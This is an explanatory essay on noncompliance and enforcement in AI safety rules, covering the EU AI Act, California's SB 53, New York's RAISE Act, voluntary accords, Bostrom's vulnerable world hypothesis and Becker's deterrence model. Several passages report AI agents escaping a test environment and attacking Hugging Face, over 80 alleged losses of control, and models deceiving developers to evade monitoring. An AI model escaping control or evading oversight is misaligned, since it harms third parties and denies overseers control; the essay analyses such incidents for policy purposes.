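# Tolerated violations and zero tolerance in AI safety rules

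## Noncompliance, tolerance and the AI rules now in force

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety rules are the laws, agreements and voluntary commitments that govern how companies and states build and release AI systems, in order to prevent serious harm. Some of those bound by a rule will break it, as some drivers speed and some taxpayers understate their income. The share breaking it at a given time is the noncompliance rate. Authorities ordinarily tolerate a rate above zero. They catch and punish some offenders afterwards and accept that others will get away with it. Whether this approach can work for AI safety rules depends on the violation.

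Suppose a company releases a new AI model and publishes the legally required safety report two weeks late. For those two weeks, outsiders know less than they should about the model's risks. Then the report appears, the company may pay a fine, and little else has changed.

If a group of states signed a treaty banning a certain kind of AI system, one of them could still train such a system in secret. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted proposals. If the system is as dangerous as the signatories feared, or gives its owner a lead that rivals cannot make up, punishment may come too late to undo the harm, even if every other signatory complied.

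The late report and the secret project differ in their tolerance threshold, which is the number, share or size of violations above which a regime no longer achieves its purpose. A reporting law can still work when a fair number of reports are late, while a ban on a catastrophic technology might fail at the first successful breach. Reactive suppression, which means finding and stopping violators after they have begun, works only when detection, decision and action together take less time than the violation needs to do irreversible harm. Regulators have ample time to respond to a late report but may have very little to stop a secret project.

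### Three meanings of "zero tolerance"

People who want no violations at all often call for "zero tolerance", which can mean at least three things. It can mean a total ban, under which no amount of the thing is legal, a goal that nobody will ever break the rule, or a policy of responding to every discovered violation, however small.

A zero limit, zero-tolerance enforcement and a goal of zero harm can exist separately. In 2026 the European Union added to its AI Act a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. It took effect on 2 December, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The ban is a zero limit because it permits no amount of this material, but officials could still enforce it loosely by pursuing only the worst offenders. A city that fines every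 car its cameras catch at 51 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone enforces its limit with zero tolerance, even though the limit is not zero. A government can also sincerely aim for no road deaths and still choose which traffic offences to police.

Zero tolerance, in the strict sense, means that no violation is acceptable and the authorities act on every one they find. It does nothing about the violations they don't find, so a zero-tolerance regime with poor detection can have a higher noncompliance rate than a lenient regime in which the authorities detect almost every violation.

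### Compute, training and open weights

Many AI rules cover systems based on their compute, the computing power used to train or run them. To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs fit the training data or earn a high score. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, each counted as one FLOP.

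California's law on the most capable models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to a "frontier model", which it defines as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a large run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

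Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers selling access to a model whose weights stay on the company's own servers, and also publishing the weights, which makes it an open-weights model. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run an open-weights model, so the company has no way to retrieve the copies, whereas it can later withdraw a model if it has only sold access.

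A rule about deployment also doesn't cover the period before it, when a developer can train a model and use it internally for months. SB 53 addresses this period mainly through reporting requirements. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

The figure of 10^26 is a compute threshold, which determines which developers must comply. It has no bearing on the tolerance threshold, which is how much noncompliance the regime can survive. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations has not violated the law, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Lowering the compute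 threshold would bring more developers under the law, and might also raise the number of violators even if no developer changed its conduct.

### The European Union's fines

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, the adaptable kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them did not begin until 2 August 2026. For a year, a provider could break a binding law without any risk of a fine from the Commission. The drafters deliberately delayed enforcement to give companies time to adapt, and they accepted some noncompliance in the meantime.

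Since August the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, has had a graduated set of powers, which 高 lists by article. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

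The staff behind these powers is small. Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, published days before the powers began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks into its new role, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also relies on others to report violations. Members of the public can complain, companies that build on someone else's model have their own channel, and people who work with AI providers can report in confidence through a whistleblower tool.

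Member states have themselves been late. The Act gave them until 2 August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing. About 70% of the governments responsible for much of the Act's enforcement had therefore not complied. The Act remains in force despite this, though the Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those embedded in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

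### The American states

The United States has no comparable federal statute. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other two.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does if so, but the company largely decides the content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this arrangement, arguing that the companies hold much of the expertise and that premature rules could entrench bad policy. Government's role is to check the companies' claims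 and collect evidence for later laws.

As a result, much of what counts as a violation of SB 53 is a breach of the company's own promises, and a developer that promises little has few commitments to break. A developer can also make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A low noncompliance rate under SB 53 could therefore mean that developers are careful or that their frameworks commit them to little, and the rate alone would not be enough to tell which.

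A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about risk or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, and added an exception for good-faith statements. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the fine alone will hardly deter it, though publicity and litigation might.

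New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same kinds of failure. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher penalty for later violations suggests that the drafters expected some repeat offenders. New York also requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

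The RAISE Act has one provision that resembles a licensing requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a filing that identifies the company, its principal owners and its contacts. New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. A full year without the statement would cost $365,000 in daily penalties. Although the provision is worded as a prohibition, the daily charge looks more like a late fee, and a developer could treat it as one unless other penalties follow.

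Independent checking is also some way off. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405's registry of auditors is not due until January 2029, and that the state does not bar unregistered people from auditing until then.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

At the federal level, the Trump administration has preferred agreement to regulation, an approach the vice president praised when the White House presented its accord with industry, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants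 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Accord at first had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Faisal reports no penalty for missing the December deadline, though a company that missed it would break its word to the President, which may have consequences of its own. This could change, since the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The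 government also has other means of enforcement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as Lawfare recounted in October.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is looser still. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's report that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Violations of such a text are hard to identify, because a company that skips an outside test can answer that the test was not appropriate. Nobody can calculate a noncompliance rate without identifying violations.

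### What is known about compliance

The most systematic measurement covers eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was about 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

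These scores measure demonstrated compliance. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, so actual compliance on security may be higher than 17%. Compliance with other commitments may be lower than the scores suggest, since a company can describe a practice that it follows only loosely. The study does establish that, for most of the commitments, most of the time, an outsider could not confirm that companies were keeping their word, and the arrangement continued anyway.

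The evidence on SB 53 is thinner and comes mostly from one critic. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. The watchdog argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, under OpenAI's safety policy, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it was confident in its compliance (Fortune, 2026).

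By September the watchdog had counted at least three violations. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. Its next three major releases carried no tiers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

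It is easy to check that the tiers are missing, and OpenAI does not supply them in its public response. The legal significance of their absence is less certain. OpenAI maintains that the older policy remains the foundation of its approach and that it complies with SB 53. Only the Attorney General can take the question to court. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

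One company's lapses matter more under the White House Accord than one taxpayer's do under tax law, because the Accord has only six corporate signatories. A single violator makes the noncompliance rate 17%, the lowest possible rate above zero. Tolerating "a small share" of violators makes sense for millions of taxpayers but has little meaning in a group this size, where what matters is which company breaks the rule and how badly.

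The most serious AI incident of 2026 may not have violated SB 53's reporting duty. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, and a state official told a hearing in August that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable if it results from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law limits to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring is also reportable, but only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A law can thus tolerate dangerous conduct by not defining it as a violation, and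 noncompliance rates then omit that conduct.

The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 15 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, missed signs of the escape for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then withheld details of those incidents from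 investigators. These remain one side's claims in a new case. If the figure of 80 is right, the public had not known about the great majority of such incidents.

Three days after the suit, the state published proposals to change how it deals with violations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the proposals, which are not yet law, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53's penalties apply only after a developer has failed in a duty, whereas a shutdown order could interrupt harm while it was still under way, if officials learned of it in time.

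## How harm depends on the number and duration of violations

The value of an order that stops a violation in progress depends on how the harms of separate violations combine and on how long each violation takes to do its damage.

### Three shapes of harm

The harm from shoplifting is additive. If each theft costs a shop £30, then 100 thefts cost it £3,000, and a guard who prevents half of them saves half the money. The shop can tolerate a low, steady rate of theft, and at some point another guard costs more than the thefts he would prevent.

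Other violations do almost no harm until they become common. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. A regime that held participation to 10% would have about 800 million violators and would still prevent the devastation. A threshold like this leaves a lot of room for tolerance, provided the authorities know roughly where it lies and how close violations are to reaching it. They may not know this if the harm appears suddenly, as in one of Bostrom's variations on climate change, where greenhouse gases build up with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply.

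Sometimes a single violation does all the harm. Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies. One lets five semi-skilled people build a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year, and the other lets them make, in the same time, a biological agent that kills billions after one release. He thinks most cities could escape destruction in the nuclear case, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years in the biological case, since only one group has to succeed. A police force that missed one group in a hundred might therefore be adequate against the nuclear device but useless against the biological agent.

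The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew similar distinctions for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Economists had traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. For example, if several neighbouring countries try to keep out a disease, the one with the laxest border controls may determine whether it arrives. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines how much everyone gets, as when several laboratories look for a cure and only one needs to succeed.

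When any one developer could cause a catastrophe, safety is close to a weakest-link good, because one reckless developer could cause it even if the other 999 are careful. Some safety work is a best-shot good instead. Once one company finds a flaw in software that everybody uses and publishes the fix, it matters much less that the others never looked. A rule requiring every company to search for such flaws could still work with a very high noncompliance rate.

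People also behave differently under the two rules. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's (1989) *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, participants contributed in sequence and free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. This is mildly encouraging for the most dangerous technologies, but it applies only to people who want the good in question. Someone who wants a catastrophe, or thinks the danger is imaginary, has no such reason to contribute.

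### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's pathogen is part of a larger argument about people who want a catastrophe. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and that no punishment could deter them. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide.

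The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The changes he has in mind are policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing such an act, and global governance strong enough to bind every state. He illustrates the first with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone wears and that software monitors continuously. Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?* that in the extreme case, even one person slipping past the surveillance would be unacceptable. This demand is stricter than zero-tolerance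 enforcement, which deals only with the violations that officials find.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be one, ten or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If there are 8,000 potential attackers, cutting them to 4,000 helps only when the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. That range covers 0.3 of the 3.9 orders of magnitude between 1 and 8,000, so the risk falls by about 8%.

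Critics have attacked both the premise and the remedy. In a 2018 blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against building policy around extreme and unlikely cases. A flat trend removes one reason to think dangerous new technologies are close, but it can't refute a hypothesis about technologies nobody has invented yet. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear. He points out that their existence depends on contingent facts as well as on physics. For instance, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems can already fight. Nielsen still takes the vulnerable world seriously,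 and recalls an American admiral, an expert in explosives, who was certain the atomic bomb would never go off.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the surveillance remedy on the grounds that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size. He argues that totalitarian repression radicalises people, so a surveillance state could create some of the attackers it was built to catch. If he is right, surveillance may stop more plots but also provoke more, so the overall risk could rise or fall. His main illustration is a character in a novel, and he does not estimate the size of the effect. Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that treating possible risks as security threats tends to make emergency measures permanent, and that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in the name of humanity.

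Bostrom concedes much of this. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not say whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its dangers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a republished episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that he chose the name "freedom tag" to sound Orwellian and that he is agnostic about whether such monitoring would make the future better. He argues more firmly against the suggestion that governments could wait until a threat is visible, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

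None of these critics disputes that if a technology let one person devastate civilisation, and thousands would try, a regime that stopped 99% of them would fail. The disagreement is over whether any real technology fits that description, and what it would be worth giving up to guard against one.

### The yearly chance of a catastrophe

Between a harmless violation and a certain disaster lie violations that each carry some chance of disaster. Suppose there are n violators, each with a chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that their chances are independent. One violator gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − q, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

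1 − (1 − q)^n

As Bostrom observes in a note, this kind of probability approaches one as the number of independent actors grows.

If 2% of 1,000 companies that deploy AI models break a safety rule, there are 20 violators. The table shows the yearly chance of catastrophe from these 20, and from smaller numbers of violators, at three values of q.

| Violators | q = 0.001 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
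| 20 | 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 10% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

A noncompliance rate of 2% can thus mean a yearly risk of 2% or 64%, depending on q. Halving the number of violators halves the risk at the lowest value of q, but makes almost no difference at the highest value until only a few violators remain.

The formula also gives the largest tolerable number of violators. If society will accept a yearly risk of R, and both R and q are small, that number is roughly R divided by q. For a limit of 1% a year, it is 10 when q is 0.001. When q is 0.05 it is 0.2, so even one violator active all year is too many. Risk also accumulates over time, and 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years.

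Nobody has measured q for the most capable AI systems, and it surely differs between violators. If 19 of the 20 violators have a q of 0.001 and the other has a q of 0.05, the total risk is about 7%. Removing the 19 lowers the risk only to 5%, while removing the one with the higher q lowers it to 2%, so an agency that measures its success by the number of cases closed would wrongly focus on the 19.

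Companies that obey the rule can also cause catastrophes. If each of the 980 compliant deployers has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one each year, together they add a yearly risk of about 9%, which is more than 20 violators add at a q of 0.001. Eliminating every violation would then leave most of the risk, and reducing the rest would require a stricter rule. Bostrom's extreme example is a physics experiment that destroys the planet even though everyone involved acted responsibly.

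Independence is a strong assumption for AI, because many deployers run the same few models and could share a flaw. Suppose a shared flaw creates a 5% chance each year that all 20 violators cause a disaster, and that otherwise none does. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 5%, down from 64% with independent violators, but all 20 disasters happen together. This is an improvement for a harm that is complete after one violation, but it can be far worse for a threshold harm. If emergency services can cope with up to nine disasters in a year, the chance that they are overwhelmed rises from about one in 90 million with independent violators to 5% with the shared flaw.

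Uncertainty about q has a similar effect. Experts might think q is equally likely to be zero, because the models are safe, or 0.1, because they are dangerous. The average is still 0.05, but the yearly risk from 20 violators is 44%, and halving their number lowers it only to 33%. Finding out which value is right would be worth more than catching a few extra violators.

### How long violations last

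The example so far assumes that each violator stays active all year. In a steady state, the number active at once equals the number of new violators per year times the average time, in years, before the authorities remove them (Little's law in queueing theory). If 20 deployers a year start violating the rule and each continues for a year, 20 are active at any time. If the authorities remove them after an average of 0.1 year, or about five weeks, then 20 × 0.1 = 2 are active, and the noncompliance rate falls from 2% to 0.2%.

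When the danger is spread evenly over the time a violator is active, a regulator that can't reduce the number of violators can lower the risk just as much by removing them sooner. At a q of 0.05, cutting the average stay from a year to five weeks lowers the yearly risk from 64% to about 10%, as would deterring nine violators in ten. Either change leaves an average of about two violators active at a time, as do ten new violators a year who each stay active for 0.2 years.

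Shortening violations does not make up for having more of them when the danger comes at the start. A developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model may do the lasting damage on the first day, since nobody can recall the copies, which can keep spreading exponentially. If each such release has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, 20 releases in a year produce a 64% risk whether officials act after five weeks or five years, so only reducing the number of releases would help.

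Stopping slow violations quickly can reduce harm by more than the simple multiplication suggests. If a secret training run takes 100 days and does no harm before it finishes, authorities who always stop such runs within five weeks eliminate the risk. Stopping them within five weeks on average is not enough, because the slowest cases matter more than the average for harms of this kind. Suppose an undetected run has the same chance of being stopped each day. With an average of five weeks, about 6.5% of runs would last beyond 100 days, and with 20 runs a year the chance that at least one finishes is 74%.

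### The timing condition

Written as an inequality, with the clock starting when a violation begins, the limit on reactive suppression is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

The time it takes to detect a violation depends on how often inspectors check and how likely each check is to succeed. If inspectors come every three months and catch half the violations present at each visit, the average delay is four and a half months. If they caught every violation, the average would be a month and a half, because violations begin at random points between visits. Some violations require visible preparations, such as large purchases of chips. If officials spot these, they have more time to respond before the violation begins.

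Decision time depends on how much evidence officials need before they may act and how closely the violation resembles legal activity. Action time runs from the order until the last machine stops or the last copy is gone, so it depends on how many machines or copies there are and who controls them. The other side of the inequality, the time to irreversible harm, depends on the violation. For a secret project, it might be the length of a training run plus the time needed to turn the model into a weapon or a decisive lead over rivals. Bostrom similarly asks how long his imagined attackers need, how visible their preparations are, and whether an observer could tell those preparations from innocent behaviour.

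All four times vary from case to case, so what matters in practice is how often the response arrives too late. An occasional late response adds only one more loss when harms are additive, but late responses must be extremely rare when a single violation can do all the harm. At twenty violations a year, for example, the authorities would have to be late in no more than about one case in 20,000 to keep the chance of even one late response in a decade below 1%.

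The inequality also assumes that the inspectors, legal powers and technical means of intervention already exist. If a government has to create them after the first violation, the time this takes counts too. Bostrom notes that a danger might become obvious to all only after the deadline for acting has passed. Among other things, he suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he accepts that a surveillance system on standby would tempt a would-be dictator.

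### Where AI harms fall

The harm from most fraud committed with AI is additive, so halving the number of frauds roughly halves the losses. It is less clearly additive if imitation becomes so common that people stop trusting phone calls and documents, because honest callers would then lose out too. That kind of damage may have a threshold that is hard to see in advance. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, Bostrom makes a similar point about social media, that people might not notice a decline in public discourse until it was far advanced.

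The harm from biased decisions is also additive, but the number of people affected is a better measure of it than the number of violators. One company whose hiring software rejects qualified applicants on the basis of race may affect more people than 500 small employers who discriminate without such software. A regulator could tolerate many small offenders while a single large one did most of the harm.

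A single missing safety report usually does little harm. If most companies stopped reporting, officials would no longer know what was happening across the industry, which suggests a threshold beyond which the harm rises sharply. The best-shot rule applies when several companies have seen the same danger, since one report is then enough to warn everybody. If only one company has seen it, a missing report can remove the only warning, and the harm from not reporting then follows the same pattern as the harm from the danger itself.

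Loss of control over an AI system is the most disputed case. If a system could copy itself irreversibly and resist every attempt to stop it, one failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But the incidents known so far have been limited. None of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's suit against OpenAI ended in catastrophe. If they were comparable and independent, 80 such incidents would be good evidence that the chance of catastrophe per incident was below about 4%. That is weak reassurance, because if the chance were 3%, another 80 incidents would have a 91% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. More capable models could also be more dangerous than those involved so far.

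Bostrom's distinction between the bomb and the pathogen also applies to the misuse of AI to kill large numbers of people. Attacks with local effects are each terrible, but their total harm grows with their number, while a single release could be enough to cause an engineered pandemic. In the conversation with Greenberg that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Bostrom said that an AI tool for designing biological weapons was among the likelier sources of a civilisation-ending technology, but in the Gulan Media interview he judged AI and biotechnology to be still "at least a little bit off" from that stage. Whether one release would be enough depends as much on how far the pathogen would spread, and how quickly vaccines and other countermeasures could contain it, as on AI.

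## Why deterrence leaves some violations in place

When the harms of separate violations simply add up, a government can ask how much it should spend to prevent one more. The economist Gary Becker formalized this problem in 1968. In the reprinted essay, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he asks "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished", and his answer to both is usually more than zero.

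### Becker's model

Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying. For someone who is indifferent to risk and looks only at the average outcome, a violation pays when

gain > chance of punishment × size of punishment

Suppose an AI developer can save $20 million by skipping a required safety test, and the penalty is $50 million. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is $15 million and the developer skips the test. At 50% the expected penalty is $25 million, so it complies. At 40% the expected penalty equals the savings.

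Raising the chance of detection takes inspectors, technical staff and lawyers. Becker counts three losses to society: the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. A fine transfers money from one party to another, so its cost to society is close to zero, whereas prison harms the prisoner and costs the taxpayer money. The authorities should stop adding enforcement when any more would cost more than the losses it would prevent.

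Imagine 100 developers whose savings from skipping the test range evenly from zero to $50 million. With a $50 million penalty, each extra percentage point in the chance of detection deters one more of them. Suppose each violation does $90 million of harm, and the first percentage point costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on. The 90th point costs as much as the harm it prevents, and the 91st costs more, so the authorities should stop at 90%, which leaves ten violators.

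Becker would leave 40% of developers noncompliant, because he subtracts the offender's gain from the harm. At 60% detection, the next developer to comply gives up $30 million in savings, so society gains only $60 million, which is what the 60th percentage point of detection costs. His colleague George Stigler objected to this subtraction in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), doubting that society places any value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains. Subtracting the gain is easier to defend for a safety test, since the money saved could pay for something useful, but doing so raises the best noncompliance rate in this example from 10% to 40%.

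Both answers depend on the harm being moderate. If each violation did $10 billion of harm, even raising detection from 99% to 100% would be well worth the $100 million cost, and by the same reasoning it would be best to eliminate violations altogether.

A higher penalty would also eliminate these violations, and at lower cost. With a penalty of $500 million, the authorities would need to catch only one violator in ten to make the expected penalty $50 million, and detection would cost $55 million in total. Becker saw that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a very small chance of a very large punishment. One obstacle he mentions is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so severe.

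### Marginal deterrence

Stigler found another problem with enormous punishments. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. A more serious offense has to carry a heavier punishment, or the punishment won't deter offenders from going further. Economists call this marginal deterrence.

Suppose the developer has to run five tests, each costing $20 million, and the penalty is $50 million however many it skips. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is $25 million. That is more than the $20 million saved by skipping one test, but less than the $40 million saved by skipping two or the $100 million saved by skipping all five. The flat penalty therefore deters the developer from skipping one test but not from skipping several. A penalty of $50 million per skipped test would deter both.

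A treaty that applied its harshest sanction to any breach of a cap on training compute would have the same defect. The sanction would give a state 1% over the cap no reason to stop before it reached ten times the cap. A zero-tolerance treaty can avoid this by responding to every breach but more harshly to worse ones. Stigler also expects governments to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises those offenders' chance of punishment.

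Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, modelled a case in which officials monitor every level of an activity at the same rate. They concluded that penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A compute threshold does this when it exempts smaller training runs from a rule.

Stigler notes that mistakes by the authorities also weaken deterrence, because they make obedience less valuable. If inspectors wrongly fined 20% of the developers that ran the test, complying would cost $20 million for the test plus an expected $10 million in undeserved fines, while skipping the test would cost only $25 million. An agency that tries to punish every violation on weak evidence could therefore end up with more violations.

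### Certainty and severity

Research on crime suggests that the chance of punishment matters more than its size, whereas in the simplest version of Becker's model doubling either has the same effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin stresses that it is the certainty of apprehension that matters, whatever the sentence that follows.

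Nagin relies on five studies of the threat of imprisonment. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years or more. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. A programme of longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. Two studies found no convincing evidence that young people offended less when they came under the harsher adult courts. The most effective threat was a brief spell in jail. When it was imminent, it gave people in an experiment a powerful incentive to pay their overdue court fines. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, though even a punishment that is certain must be unpleasant to deter people.

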